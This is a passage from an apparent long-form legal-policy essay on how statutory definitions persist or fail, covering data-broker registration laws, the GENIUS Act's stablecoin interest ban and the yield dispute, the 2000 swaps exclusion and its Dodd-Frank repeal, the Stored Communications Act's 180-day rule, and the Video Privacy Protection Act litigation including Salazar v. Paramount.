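Weak penalties help explain the gaps. Until the 2026 changes take effect, a company that fails to register in Vermont faces a fine of $50 a day, capped at $10,000 a year, and there is no fine for registering with false information. Kriger told the committee that one broker left a massive breach out of its filing while a group of states, including Vermont, was investigating that breach. The new act raises the fine to $200 a day and adds a $25,000 penalty for materially incorrect filings. It does not address jurisdiction, which is another obstacle. A Vermont court recently dismissed the state's suit against Clearview AI, which had copied billions of photographs from the web for facial recognition, because the company had too little contact with Vermont.

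### California's deletion system

Registration has mattered more in California since January 1, 2026, when the state opened its Delete Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP). Residents can use it to send one free deletion request to every registered broker. Before that, someone who wanted all the brokers to delete their data had to find hundreds of companies and write to each one.

The Delete Act phased the system in slowly. Brokers did not have to begin collecting requests from the platform until August 1, 2026. They must now check it at least every 45 days and then have up to 45 days to act, so a person who signed up on the first day may have waited until the autumn for some deletions. Brokers must also keep deleting new data about that person as it comes in. Independent audits of their compliance begin only in 2028.

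The definition limits which data people can have deleted through the platform. A request does not cover data held by the weather app, data a shop collected from its own customers, or a credit bureau's credit files. It also does not reach brokers that never registered. The privacy agency set up an enforcement unit for data brokers in November 2025, shortly before the platform launched. The wording of "direct relationship" now matters more than it did in 2018, when a company that fell within Vermont's definition had to fill in a form and pay $100. A company that falls within California's definition may have to delete some of the data it sells.

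### The federal bureau's attempt

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau tried to close the original gap in December 2024 by proposing a wider reading of the 1970 act. A company that sold information about people's credit history, credit score, debts or income would generally have counted as a consumer reporting agency, however the buyer intended to use the information. The proposal would also have covered identifying details, such as names, addresses and Social Security numbers, that credit bureaus sold separately.

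Under this reading, the list of people short of money would have been a consumer report even if a furniture store held it. The bureau had a decent textual argument, since the act covers information "expected to be used" for credit decisions, and lenders use income and debts to make those decisions. The industry answered that the act regulates reports supplied for certain purposes, and that a rule that ignored purpose would rewrite the act. After *Loper Bright*, a court would have had to choose between these readings for itself, and the bureau could not have counted on winning.

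In May 2025, under new leadership, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its proposed data broker rule before any court had reviewed it, saying the rule no longer matched the bureau's interpretation of the Fair Credit Reporting Act. A seller of financial profiles can still fall outside the act's 1970 definition of a consumer reporting agency by carefully choosing its customers and contract terms. Whether it must register as a data broker depends on the state.

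## The stablecoin law of 2025

A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer tries to hold at a fixed price, usually one dollar. In the most common kind, a company gives a customer a token for a dollar and keeps the dollar in bank deposits or short-term government debt until somebody returns the token.

The first federal law on stablecoins, the U.S. Congress's *GENIUS Act* (2025), bans issuers from paying interest to holders. An issuer may be able to avoid this ban by letting a partner make the payment, much as a data seller can avoid the 1970 credit-reporting act by choosing its customers. Banks and crypto companies have fought over that gap since the act passed. The act does not take effect until January 18, 2027, so it is too early to tell whether its definitions will persist, but the dispute can show how companies with opposing interests contest a definition.

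### Earlier rules and failed bills

New York's financial regulator began requiring a license for virtual-currency businesses in 2015. Its definition of "virtual currency" covered nearly any digital unit used for payment or to store value, with exceptions such as game tokens and loyalty points. It did not distinguish stablecoins from bitcoin. Because the regulator had created the definition and the license itself, it could publish standards for dollar-backed coins in 2022 without new legislation.

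The European Union's 2023 regulation on crypto-assets sorted stablecoins by what they track. An "e-money token" follows one official currency, and an "asset-referenced token" follows something else, such as gold or a basket of currencies. The regulation bars both issuers and companies that hold or trade the tokens for customers from paying interest on either kind. Interest includes any benefit that depends on how long somebody holds a token. Congress could therefore have copied a wider ban when it wrote its own two years later.

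Several American bills failed in the meantime. In 2020 three House Democrats proposed requiring every issuer to have a bank charter. In May 2022 the stablecoin TerraUSD collapsed. It relied mainly on a program that let holders swap each coin for a dollar's worth of Luna, a second token from the same company. When holders rushed to swap their coins, the program created Luna so fast that both tokens became nearly worthless, and investors lost roughly $40 billion. A 2023 House bill would have paused new coins of this design for two years, and a 2024 Senate bill would have banned them.

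The House's own stablecoin bill, *H. R. 2392* (2025), also included a two-year pause, but the Senate's GENIUS Act did not. The House passed the Senate's version 308–122 on July 17, according to the law firm Paul Hastings' guide *The GENIUS Act*, and President Trump signed it the next day.

### What counts as a payment stablecoin

Congress defined a "payment stablecoin" as a token that is used, or designed to be used, for payment or settlement, and whose issuer is obligated to redeem it for a fixed amount of money and leads people to expect a stable value. The definition is based on the issuer's promise and does not mention reserves, so an issuer cannot escape the law by failing to hold any.

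| Product | Payment stablecoin? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| USDC, from the company Circle | Yes | Circle promises to redeem each coin for a dollar |
| A coin whose issuer promises a dollar but holds no reserves | Yes, and its issuer breaks the law | The promise is enough |
| TerraUSD | Probably not | Holders could claim only another token |
| A bank deposit recorded on a blockchain | No | A carve-out excludes deposits |

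A bank can put its customers' deposits on a blockchain and still pay interest on them, because the law's ban on interest covers only payment stablecoins.

It seems odd that the law leaves out TerraUSD's design, the one that failed most spectacularly. From July 2028, crypto exchanges may sell Americans payment stablecoins only from approved issuers, but this rule would not stop them from selling a new coin with TerraUSD's design. The act only told the Treasury to study such coins within a year. Still, the omission helps their makers less than it appears to, because the coins also don't get the act's exemption from securities law. In 2023 a federal judge held that TerraUSD's maker had sold it as an unregistered security.

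### Issuers and reserves

Only a "permitted payment stablecoin issuer" may issue these coins in the United States. Anyone who knowingly takes part in unapproved issuance can be sentenced to five years in prison. A bank can issue coins through a subsidiary. Other companies can apply to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Treasury bureau that supervises national banks, or to a state regulator. A company may stay under state rules if they are substantially similar to the federal ones and it has no more than $10 billion of coins outstanding. If it exceeds that limit, it has 360 days to come under joint state and federal oversight, or it must stop issuing new coins until it is back within the limit.

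A public company that is not mainly in finance, such as a large technology company, also needs a unanimous vote from the Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) to issue a stablecoin. The act defines "public company" as one that must file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A privately held American retailer therefore does not need the vote, even if it is as large as a listed retailer that does.

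Issuers must hold at least a dollar of reserves for each dollar of coins. The reserves can be cash, bank deposits, Treasury debt that matures within 93 days, and a few similar assets. Every month, issuers must publish a report of their reserves, have an accounting firm examine it, and have their chief executive and chief financial officer certify it. If an issuer fails, coin holders have first claim on the reserves.

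These rules would have caught a coin like TerraUSD if the definition had covered it. They do less to address the main scare involving a reserve-backed coin. In March 2023 Circle disclosed that $3.3 billion of the reserves behind USDC was in Silicon Valley Bank, which had just failed, and the coin briefly fell below 90 cents. The act still allows large bank deposits and lets regulators decide how much an issuer may keep at one bank. It also limits the capital regulators can require to what an issuer needs to keep operating, plus a buffer that federal regulators may add for the same purpose.

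### Neither a security nor a commodity

The act amends five securities laws so that a payment stablecoin from a permitted issuer is not a security, and amends the Commodity Exchange Act so that the coin is not a commodity. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) had previously claimed some authority over stablecoins. In 2021 the CFTC treated the largest one, Tether, as a commodity and fined its issuer $41 million for misleading people about its reserves. In 2023 SEC staff warned Paxos, another issuer, that they might sue it for selling an unregistered security, but they dropped the matter the following year.

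Bank regulators now do most of this work for approved coins. An issuer does not have to register its coin with the SEC or publish the disclosures that securities law requires. Katten's *Payment Stablecoins Get Smart or GENIUS Like* explains that issuing the coins also no longer makes a company an "investment company", the legal category for mutual funds. This is valuable to issuers because a stablecoin issuer resembles a money market fund, which also takes in cash, buys short-term government debt and aims to keep each share worth a dollar. Unlike the fund, which passes its interest on to shareholders, the issuer keeps the interest it earns.

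The act also displaces some state law. The OCC alone licenses and supervises the nonbank issuers it approves, so they do not also need New York's license.

Issuers had good reason to want these clauses, which are industry-favored by the test used for the other laws. But Congress replaced the supervisors it removed, which it had not done when it excluded swaps from most regulation in 2000. It also made approval a condition of the exemption. A company that issues a dollar coin without permission can still fall under the SEC and the CFTC, so the exemption works much like a safe harbor.

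The drafting is slightly circular because the definition of a payment stablecoin excludes securities, while the definition of a security excludes payment stablecoins from permitted issuers. Congress addressed this by adding that a permitted issuer's coin does not become a security "solely" because it meets the conditions for a payment stablecoin. A coin that also gave holders a share of the issuer's profits might therefore still be a security.

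These clauses could make the definition hard to change later. Six financial statutes and the Bankruptcy Code now take the definition from section 2 of the act. Under the rule in *Jam*, a court could hold that those references keep the 2025 wording even if Congress amends section 2. To be sure of changing the definition everywhere, Congress would have to amend all eight laws.

### How a holder can still earn a return

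In one sentence, the law bars issuers from paying "the holder of any payment stablecoin any form of interest or yield", in cash or anything else, "solely in connection with" holding, using or retaining the coin.

Suppose a customer buys $1,000 of USDC and leaves it in an account at Coinbase, an exchange. Circle puts the money in Treasury debt and similar assets. *The OCC Left One Door Open on Stablecoin Yield* (Gayed, 2026) gives a rate of 3.5 percent for reserve income, which comes to $35 a year on $1,000. Once the act takes effect, Circle may not pay the customer any of that just for holding the coin.

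However, Circle shares its reserve income with Coinbase, which in turn pays rewards to its customers (Daodu, *What Is a Stablecoin Reward*, 2026). Coinbase pays up to 3.5 percent, while the average savings account pays 0.38 percent (ABC News, *Cryptocurrency companies can keep paying interest-like rewards*, 2026).

The exchanges have a strong textual argument that they can legally pay rewards, because the interest ban applies to issuers and Coinbase is not the issuer. The act has a separate term for exchanges, "digital asset service provider", which Congress used when it restricted which coins they may sell but not in the interest ban. The banks can answer that an issuer still pays interest when it sends the money through a third party. This answer is most persuasive for affiliates. If an issuer such as Circle could set up a sister company to pay the interest, the ban would have almost no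 effect, and courts try to avoid readings with that result. The banks' argument is weaker against an independent exchange that chooses to spend its own revenue on rewards.

The word "solely" may allow another kind of payment. A customer might earn fees by putting coins in a liquidity pool, a shared stock of tokens that other people trade against. That customer takes on some risk and provides a service, so the payment is not only for holding the coin.

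Banks wanted the ban because they feared losing deposits. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, had publicly urged Congress in March 2025 to let issuers pay interest. The banks got a ban that covers issuers, but it is less clear whether anyone asked Congress to leave exchanges out of it. The ban also has some benefit for issuers, since it gives them a reason to keep the $35 unless a partner such as Coinbase can bargain for it.

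### The OCC changes its mind

In August 2025, a month after the act passed, bank trade groups asked Congress to extend the ban to exchanges and affiliates. They turned out to have a better chance with the regulator, at least at first. On February 25, 2026, the OCC (2026) proposed rules that would have presumed many reward programs illegal. Dechert's *GENIUS Act*, a law firm's analysis, sets out the two conditions:

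1. The issuer has an arrangement to pay yield to an affiliate or a related third party.
2. That company, or one of its affiliates, has an arrangement to pay yield to the coin's holders.

If both were true, the OCC would treat the issuer as paying the holders itself, unless the issuer could prove otherwise. Manatt's *OCC Issues First Substantive Rulemaking Under the Genius Act* identifies Circle's arrangement with Coinbase as one target. Another was PayPal's coin, which Paxos issues and PayPal promotes with rewards.

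Morrison Foerster's *OCC Proposed Rule Implementing the GENIUS Act* objected that the act bans only issuers from paying interest. The Blockchain Association, a crypto trade group, also argued that the presumption went beyond what Congress intended, and asked the OCC to drop it. Such objections have carried more weight since *Loper Bright*. Congress expressly authorized the Treasury to define terms in the section on who may issue and sell stablecoins, and told the OCC to write rules implementing the interest ban. But it did not expressly tell the OCC to define "interest" or "pay", so a court might well have decided for itself what those words mean.

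The agencies missed their July 2026 deadline for final rules, as The Block's *OCC races to finalize GENIUS Act stablecoin rules by November* (2026) noted. The OCC's 721-page final rule, issued on October 21, dropped the presumption. The agency said it would judge reward arrangements case by case but did not list which ones were acceptable. The rule takes effect with the act in January, and rules on money laundering and sanctions will follow separately, according to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026). Law360's *OCC Finalizes Stablecoin Rules* expects the OCC's rule to set the baseline for other federal and state regimes.

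News outlets read the result differently. ABC News reported that exchanges could pass stablecoin earnings on to customers. Roll Call's *Stablecoin yield rule revives crypto vs. banking industry fight* (2026) reported that exchanges could not pay rewards simply for holding a coin, only for other activities. Gayed's reading, that the OCC stopped assuming the rewards are illegal but did not legalize them, seems the most careful. The lobbies' reactions fit that reading. The American Bankers Association complained that the rule would "preserve the status quo for crypto platforms", while the Blockchain Association thanked the OCC for listening. Neither reaction would make much sense if Coinbase had to stop paying the $35.

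Like the FCC's early reading of "information service", the OCC's first final reading of the ban may carry extra weight in court if the agency keeps it.

### What the critics fear

Banks warn that customers will move trillions of dollars from deposits into stablecoins, leaving less money for loans. Banks have an interest in keeping those deposits, since they pay only 0.38 percent on savings. The total may also be misleading, because not all of the money leaves the banking system. If Circle buys a Treasury bill with a customer's $1,000, the seller of the bill now has $1,000 to deposit. But it may well go to a different bank, and a small-town lender that loses the deposit has to replace it, probably at a higher rate. The threat to community banks is therefore more believable than the threat to lending as a whole.

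Consumer advocates, who usually oppose the banks on financial regulation, agree with them on this point. The advocates worry that customers will mistake a rewards account for a savings account, though deposit insurance does not cover the coins. Phillip Basil of Better Markets, an advocacy group, told the Associated Press that the OCC had given issuers "a free pass" to act like banks without a bank's protections. His criticism is somewhat unfair, since issuers must back every coin with cash and short-term government debt, and ordinary banks do not have to back every deposit this way. But Basil is right that an insured depositor is safer than a coin holder if the issuer's bank fails.

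### The market-structure bill

Banks and crypto companies have also fought over rewards in the Clarity Act, a much larger bill that would settle which regulator oversees other crypto tokens. The House passed its version in July 2025. In January 2026 Coinbase withdrew its support for a Senate draft, partly because the draft limited rewards, and the Senate Banking Committee postponed its vote.

Senators then tried to find wording both sides could accept. Williams reported that the July 22 draft contained yield wording that banks had already disavowed (2026, *Senate Republicans release latest crypto bill language*). By the end of the month, senators were considering whether to offer the banks' preferred wording on the Senate floor (Williams 2026, *Bank-approved yield language teeters as Senate weighs CLARITY*).

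The latest text leaves most of the decision to regulators. According to Roll Call, they would have a year to define which rewards for "bona fide activities" are not equivalent to interest on a bank deposit. The bill would allow rewards for supplying a liquidity pool, for example. Regulators could also ban rewards they had previously allowed if losing deposits had substantially harmed community banks with under $10 billion in assets. This updating power is unusual because it depends on harm to a competitor.

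A test of equivalence would be harder to avoid than the 2025 ban because it would depend on what the customer receives as well as who pays. It would also be less predictable. Coinbase's $35 looks a lot like deposit interest, but the company could require customers to do something small to earn it, and a regulator would then have to decide whether the activity was genuine.

The bill failed a procedural vote on September 15, 2026, by 49–50, short of the 60 votes it needed. CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026) reports that all the Democrats and four Republicans opposed it. Many Democrats wanted stronger ethics rules covering President Trump's crypto businesses, according to Crypto in America's *New Clarity Act text lands before key Senate vote* (2026), and yield was no longer the main obstacle. The industry could not overcome the opposition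 despite midterm election spending that Davis-Diver (2026) calls unparalleled in *The Big Crypto Whiff*.

The Clarity Act dies if the Senate does not pass it by January 3, 2027, and Daodu (2026), in *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, thinks passage by then unlikely. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, and House Democrats are discussing a broader bill of their own. Until Congress acts, the exchanges can keep paying rewards unless the OCC objects to a particular arrangement. The banks need Congress to pass new wording on rewards, which the exchanges only have to block. But crypto companies still want a market-structure law for other reasons, so the banks can keep asking for a stricter ban on yield as a condition of its passage.

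## Definitions that were overturned, went out of date or turned against industry

An act of 2000 removed most swaps, a kind of financial contract, from the authority of the SEC and the CFTC, the securities and commodities regulators. Unlike the stablecoin law, it put no other regulator in charge. Dealers wanted the exclusion and built an enormous business on it, but Congress repealed it within ten years. Of two privacy laws from the 1980s, one contains a number that technology companies have tried to remove, and the other, written for video stores, now exposes sports websites and furniture makers to lawsuits. Studying only the definitions that lasted and suited companies would make lock-in seem more common than it is.

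### How Congress excluded swaps

In a swap, two parties agree to exchange payments that depend on something outside their control, such as an interest rate. Suppose a manufacturer has a $10 million loan at a floating rate. It agrees to pay a bank a fixed 5 percent a year on $10 million, and the bank agrees to pay it the floating rate on the same amount. If the floating rate rises to 7 percent, the bank owes the manufacturer the difference, $200,000 a year, which covers the extra interest on the loan. The two never exchange the $10 million, so traders call it the "notional" amount.

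A credit default swap works more like insurance. One party pays a regular fee, and the other promises to cover the loss if a certain bond or loan defaults. But the buyer doesn't have to own the bond, so the contract can also be a plain bet.

For years nobody was sure whether swaps were legal. The Commodity Exchange Act generally banned futures contracts made away from a regulated exchange, and if a court decided that a swap was a futures contract, the party that owed money on it might refuse to pay. The CFTC exempted most swaps in 1993, but it could withdraw the exemption. In May 1998 its chair, Brooksley Born, asked in a published paper whether the market needed more rules. The Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the SEC objected publicly, and Congress froze the CFTC's rulemaking for six months. Greenberger (2010), who was a CFTC official under Born, describes how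 that opposition led to a 1999 report in which a group of senior financial regulators recommended deregulating swaps.

Congress followed the advice in December 2000, when it passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act. The act excluded swaps on interest rates, currencies, credit risk and similar things from the Commodity Exchange Act if the parties did not trade on an exchange-like facility and both were "eligible contract participants". That term covered banks, companies with more than $10 million in assets and some wealthy individuals. A title headed "Legal certainty for swap agreements" also excluded swaps from the definition of a security. The SEC could still pursue fraud in swaps based on securities, but it could not require dealers to keep records or file reports as a precaution against fraud. The 2000 act also overrode state gambling laws that a court might have used to void a swap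 as a bet.

The dealers' trade association, ISDA, soon had a guide to the act of about 50 pages on its website, *Analysis of Commodity Exchange Act Legislation* (2001). The futures exchanges, which competed with the dealers, got lighter rules of their own and permission to list futures on single stocks, which left the act with few well-funded opponents. *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000*, by the Congressional Research Service, covers the old dispute over single-stock futures alongside swaps.

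The exclusion counts as industry-favored under the test used for the other laws, because dealers sought it and Born's inquiry had raised a stricter alternative. The dealers had a fair complaint, since a market in which the loser can void the contract is dangerous for everyone in it. But Congress could have solved that problem by declaring swaps enforceable, without also forbidding regulators to ask who owed what to whom.

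Part of the act was even written to resist amendment. In an exclusion for bank products, the U.S. Congress borrowed the Commodity Exchange Act's definition of an eligible contract participant "as in effect on the date of the enactment", so narrowing the main definition later would not have changed this copy. The notional value of swaps and similar contracts worldwide grew from about $95 trillion at the end of 2000 to more than $600 trillion by the middle of 2008, so many companies were relying on the law as it stood.

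### AIG and the repeal

One of those companies was the insurer American International Group (AIG). Its London-based unit, AIG Financial Products, had sold more than $400 billion of credit default swaps, some covering securities backed by American mortgages. The unit's head, Joseph Cassano, told clients it was hard to imagine "losing $1 in any of those transactions", according to *A Second Chance at Legal Certainty* (2009).

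AIG's swaps could get it into trouble even without defaults, because many of the contracts required it to hand over collateral if the securities lost value or if AIG's own credit rating fell. Both happened in 2008. An ordinary insurer must hold reserves against the policies it sells, but no rule required AIG to do so for its swaps, and it could not find the cash for the collateral. Rating agencies downgraded the company on September 15, and the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it $85 billion the next day. The government's total commitment later reached about $182 billion.

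Greenberger (2011), in testimony to a Senate committee, treated the wider meltdown as a failure to regulate swaps. That attributes a lot to one definition, since AIG also lost heavily by lending out securities and investing the proceeds in mortgage bonds, and a federal agency, the Office of Thrift Supervision, already had authority over the whole company and failed to act in time. Still, the 2000 act is a large part of why no regulator could see how much protection AIG had sold, or make it set money aside as it sold more.

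Congress reversed the exclusion in Title VII of the Dodd-Frank Act, which President Obama signed in July 2010. The title repeals the main carve-outs and divides the market between the CFTC and the SEC, which handles swaps based on single securities. Its definition of a swap expressly includes credit default swaps and any contract that "is, or in the future becomes, commonly known to the trade as a swap". The drafters apparently wanted the definition to cover products that dealers had not yet invented.

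Many swaps must now go through a clearinghouse, which stands between the two parties and collects collateral from both as prices move. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act*, dealers also face capital and collateral requirements beyond the clearinghouse's own, cleared swaps must trade on an exchange or a similar platform, and parties must report every trade to a data repository. The collateral rules are meant to stop any firm from building up obligations it cannot pay, as AIG did.

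Dealers lost the exclusion but kept fighting over the definitions that replaced it. Dodd-Frank required the agencies to exempt firms that deal in only small amounts from the duties of a "swap dealer". The agencies first proposed a limit of $100 million a year in notional value. In 2012 they settled on $8 billion, which was due to fall to $3 billion, but in 2018 the CFTC made $8 billion permanent. Also in 2012, the Treasury secretary used authority from Congress to exempt certain foreign-exchange swaps. In 2014 Congress repealed most of a section of Dodd-Frank that would have pushed some swaps out of federally insured banks. The New York Times had reported that Citigroup's recommendations made up more than 70 of the 85 lines in an earlier House bill to do the same.

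The industry later won smaller concessions, many of them through agencies, where fewer people were watching, but it did not win back the exclusion. The lock-in ended because of a loss that was sudden, enormous and easy to trace to contracts that Congress had told regulators to leave alone. Few bad definitions cause such visible harm. People harmed by section 230 or by an unregistered data broker mostly suffer one at a time, and no single event forces Congress to act for them.

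### Why email changed status after 180 days

The Stored Communications Act, part of the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, governs when the government can obtain messages from the companies that hold them. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988* (1988), a report on a later bill, lists leading telephone and computer companies, the Chamber of Commerce, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Justice Department among the 1986 act's supporters. Companies selling email had an obvious interest in assuring customers that outsiders could not read their messages at will.

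Congress sorted services into two categories that matched the business of the time. An "electronic communication service" lets users send or receive messages. A "remote computing service" offers the public "computer storage or processing services". In 1986, a remote computing service was something like a company that used its mainframe to run a hospital's billing, because many organizations could not afford a mainframe.

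The age limit came from how email worked at the time. A subscriber usually dialed in and downloaded new messages, and the service then deleted its copies. Disk space was expensive, and services that kept backups tended to keep them for a few months at most. Congress supposed that a user who left a message on a company's computer for half a year had probably abandoned it or was using the company for storage. A House committee compared such a message to a business record held by a third party. That comparison mattered because the Supreme Court had ruled in 1976 that customers have no constitutional right to privacy in their bank's records.

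To obtain a message stored for 180 days or less, the government therefore needed a search warrant, which requires a judge to find probable cause of a crime. For an older message, it could use a subpoena, which an investigator can often issue without a judge, or a court order with a lower standard of proof. It had to notify the customer if it used either of these, but it could delay the notice.

| Message on an email company's server | What the government needed under the 1986 act |
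|---|---|
| Unopened, 30 days old | Warrant |
| Opened, 30 days old | Disputed: the Justice Department thought a subpoena was enough, but the Ninth Circuit's reading in 2004 pointed to a warrant |
| 200 days old, opened or not | Subpoena or court order, normally with notice |

The middle row shows how one company could move between the two categories. The Justice Department read the law to mean that a company was an electronic communication service for a message until the user read it, and a remote computing service if the user then left it on the server. Companies could not easily tell which rules applied to them. A paging company gave a California city transcripts of a police officer's text messages, and the trial court classed the company as a remote computing service, which could lawfully release them because the city was the paying subscriber. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit classed it as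 an electronic communication service, which could not lawfully release them to the city.

By then the reason for the 180 days had disappeared. Google launched Gmail in 2004 with a gigabyte of free space and told people they would never need to delete another message. Under the statute, a user who took this advice lost protection for each message after 180 days, although a printed copy kept at home remained protected.

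### *Warshak* and the bill that passed 419 to 0

The Sixth Circuit fixed most of the problem in *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a fraud case. Investigators had asked Steven Warshak's email provider to save copies of his future messages. They then collected about 27,000 messages with a subpoena and a court order, but no warrant, and did not tell Warshak for more than a year. The court held that people can expect the same privacy in email as in letters and phone calls, so the government needed a warrant. It also held that the Stored Communications Act was unconstitutional so far as it allowed anything less.

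(The ruling did little for Warshak. The court let prosecutors use the messages because the agents had relied on the statute in good faith, which is one way that bad wording can do harm until the moment a court strikes it down.)

*Warshak* binds federal courts in only four states, but Google, Microsoft and other large providers began to demand warrants everywhere. In 2013 the Justice Department told Congress that it saw no principled reason to treat older email differently from newer email. Only the statute's text still had to change, and the companies, civil-liberties groups and most of Congress wanted to change it.

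The first good chance to require a warrant for email came in late 2012, when the Senate Judiciary Committee added the requirement to a bill that Netflix wanted. The bill amended the video privacy law so that Netflix subscribers could share on Facebook what they watched. In the final days of the session, Congress passed the video privacy amendment without the email requirement.

The Email Privacy Act did better at first. It had more than 300 co-sponsors in the House and passed 419 to 0 in April 2016, after its supporters gave up a requirement that the government notify the person whose email it obtained. In the Senate Judiciary Committee, members tried to add other measures. Senator John Cornyn proposed letting the FBI demand records of people's internet activity, such as which sites they visited, without a judge's approval. Another amendment would have forced companies to hand over data whenever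 the police declared an emergency. The SEC, which investigates civil violations and cannot get warrants, also wanted a way to obtain email from providers, although it had told Congress that it had not used subpoenas for this since *Warshak*.

The bill's Senate sponsors, Patrick Leahy and Mike Lee, decided that these additions would leave people with less privacy than before, and withdrew the bill from the committee's agenda in June. The House passed it again by voice vote in 2017, and the Senate again took no action.

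Here a definition persisted against the wishes of the industry it governs, so persistence alone is weak evidence of whom a definition favors. Opponents of amending it only had to ask for something in exchange, without defending the number itself. *Warshak* had already given the reformers most of what they wanted in practice, so they had little to gain from such a trade. A court ruling can therefore keep an obsolete text in place by removing the urgency of amending it.

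Numbers seem especially likely to end up this way. A judge can interpret an old phrase to cover a new machine but cannot read "180 days" to mean a year, so the number applies until a court strikes it down or the legislature changes it. The compute thresholds in recent AI laws could likewise stay in force after the reasons for them no longer hold.

### "Similar audio visual materials"

The Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988 began with a profile of Robert Bork that a Washington weekly published in 1987, while the Senate was considering him for the Supreme Court. The profile was based on the 146 films his family had rented, and it infuriated senators of both parties. A vice president of the video dealers' trade association also told the Senate Judiciary Committee about a custody case in which the mother's lawyer had asked a store for the father's rental records to show that he was an unfit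 parent.

The act forbids a "video tape service provider" to knowingly disclose which videos a "consumer" requested or obtained, unless the consumer agrees or another exception applies. A provider is anyone in the business of renting out, selling or delivering "prerecorded video cassette tapes or similar audio visual materials". A person whose records are unlawfully disclosed can sue for at least $2,500, plus punitive damages and legal fees. The committee wanted a fixed sum because the harm from a loss of privacy is hard to measure in money, and it noted that critics had faulted an earlier privacy law for lacking one.

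For a long time this wording caused companies little trouble. Paramount Global's *Brief for Respondent* (2026) says that nobody brought a case for eight years, and that the penalties ended the practice that had prompted the law. After video moved online, the streaming service Hulu faced a class action for allegedly sharing data about what its users watched. According to Mondaq (2012), Hulu argued that "materials" are physical things and that Congress had been thinking of shops.

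In August 2012 a federal magistrate judge in California disagreed, holding that the phrase concerns a video's content, not how it is delivered. *Court Declines to Dismiss Video Privacy Protection Act Claims against Hulu*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the judge's view that Congress wanted to protect viewing habits "regardless of the business model or media format involved". Users who paid Hulu nothing also counted as consumers, according to Halpert and Lucente (2012). A year later the same judge ruled that users did not have to prove actual injury to collect the $2,500 (Graham, 2013). Graham also reported that Netflix had settled a similar suit for $9 million.

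Hulu won after four years because the plaintiffs could not show that it knew Facebook would connect a user's identity with a video's title. But IAPP's *Court Sides with Hulu in VPPA Case, Grants Summary Judgment with Prejudice* warned other companies that, at $2,500 a violation, a busy site that discloses data millions of times a day could owe more than it is worth.

Congress passed the Netflix amendment a few months after the first Hulu ruling. It let viewers consent online, and for up to two years at a time, but did not change the definitions of "video tape service provider" or "consumer." Streaming companies that thought the Hulu court had misread the statute had a chance to seek new wording while Congress was amending it.

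Newer suits concern the Meta Pixel, a tracking code. When someone logged into Facebook opens a page with the pixel, the browser can send Facebook the page's address and the person's Facebook ID. Plaintiffs argue that if the address names a video, the site has disclosed what that person watched. Paramount says in its brief that lawyers file hundreds of these class actions a year, and that the defendants have included La-Z-Boy, Chick-fil-A and the maker of Folgers coffee, all of which put promotional videos on their websites.

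### *Salazar v. Paramount*

Michael Salazar signed up for a free email newsletter from 247Sports, a college sports site that Paramount owns, and watched free videos on the site while logged into Facebook. He sued on behalf of a class that, according to the complaint, includes hundreds of thousands of people. The minimum damages for a class of 200,000 would be $500 million.

The dispute is over whether subscribing to a newsletter made Salazar a "consumer". The act defines a consumer as anyone who rents, buys or subscribes to "goods or services from a video tape service provider". Appeals courts split two to two (Jennings, 2026, *US Supreme Court To Define Who Can Sue*). The Second and Seventh Circuits read the definition to cover any goods or services from such a provider, while the Sixth and D.C. Circuits limited it to audiovisual ones.

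Salazar's reading is simpler. Congress did not limit "goods or services" to video, although it did mention video when defining the information the act protects. A dissenting judge in the Sixth Circuit added that department stores and supermarkets also rented tapes in the 1980s, so Congress knew that video providers sold other things.

Paramount answers that the words "from a video tape service provider" refer to what such a business provides in that role. It also argues that the opposing reading gives an odd result, because if two people watch the same free clip on Chick-fil-A's website, only the one who once bought a chicken sandwich from the company can sue. This is a good objection, but Paramount's reading also has a problem, since it would let a site report everything a free viewer watches.

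The Supreme Court agreed in January 2026 to hear *Salazar v. Paramount Global*. Business interests, including Meta, newspapers, retailers and film studios, filed eleven briefs on June 30 (docket, U.S. Supreme Court's *Michael Salazar, Petitioner v. Paramount Global, dba 247Sports* (2025)). The Chamber of Commerce warned of "a sweeping and harmful transformation of the internet" if Salazar won (MediaPost's *Chamber Of Commerce, Meta, Others Side With Paramount In Video Privacy Battle* (2026)).

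At the argument on October 14, Justice Elena Kagan called the statute's language "relatively clear" and told Paramount's lawyer, Paul Clement, that companies could get consent or stop selling people's information. Clement replied that they might put everything behind a paywall instead. Justice Samuel Alito asked why so many lower-court judges had rejected Salazar's literal reading, according to Kunzelman (2026), in *Blockbuster-era law governing privacy of video rentals gets a fresh look*. Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Is Leaning Toward a Digital Privacy Victory*, expected Salazar to win, perhaps with limits on suits like this one, while Law360's *Justices Appear Wary Of Broad Reach For Video Privacy Law* emphasized that several justices worried about a flood of litigation.

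The Court had not ruled by late November 2026, so the appeals courts' conflicting rules still apply. A win for Salazar would let newsletter subscribers sue anywhere in the country, but they would still have to prove that the site disclosed protected information. In 2025 the Second Circuit held that information is protected only if an ordinary person could use it to identify a viewer, and that a string of code containing a Facebook ID doesn't qualify. That ruling has stopped most pixel suits in the circuit, even though the court reads "consumer" broadly. A win for Paramount would shield most retailers and news sites from suits based on newsletter subscriptions, while paid streaming services would still be covered by the law.

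The law may not have outgrown its original purpose as much as companies claim. Paramount quotes the 1988 committee report as saying that a store must protect "only those transactions involving the purchase of video tapes and not other products", which suggests a narrow purpose. But the same report quotes Senator Leahy's fear that linked computers would make it easy to build a profile of what a person buys, eats and watches, and an ACLU lawyer's warning that businesses wanted personal information for advertising. Tracking pixels do roughly what the senators feared, though the senators probably did not foresee a furniture company paying $2,500 to each customer who watched a video about recliners.

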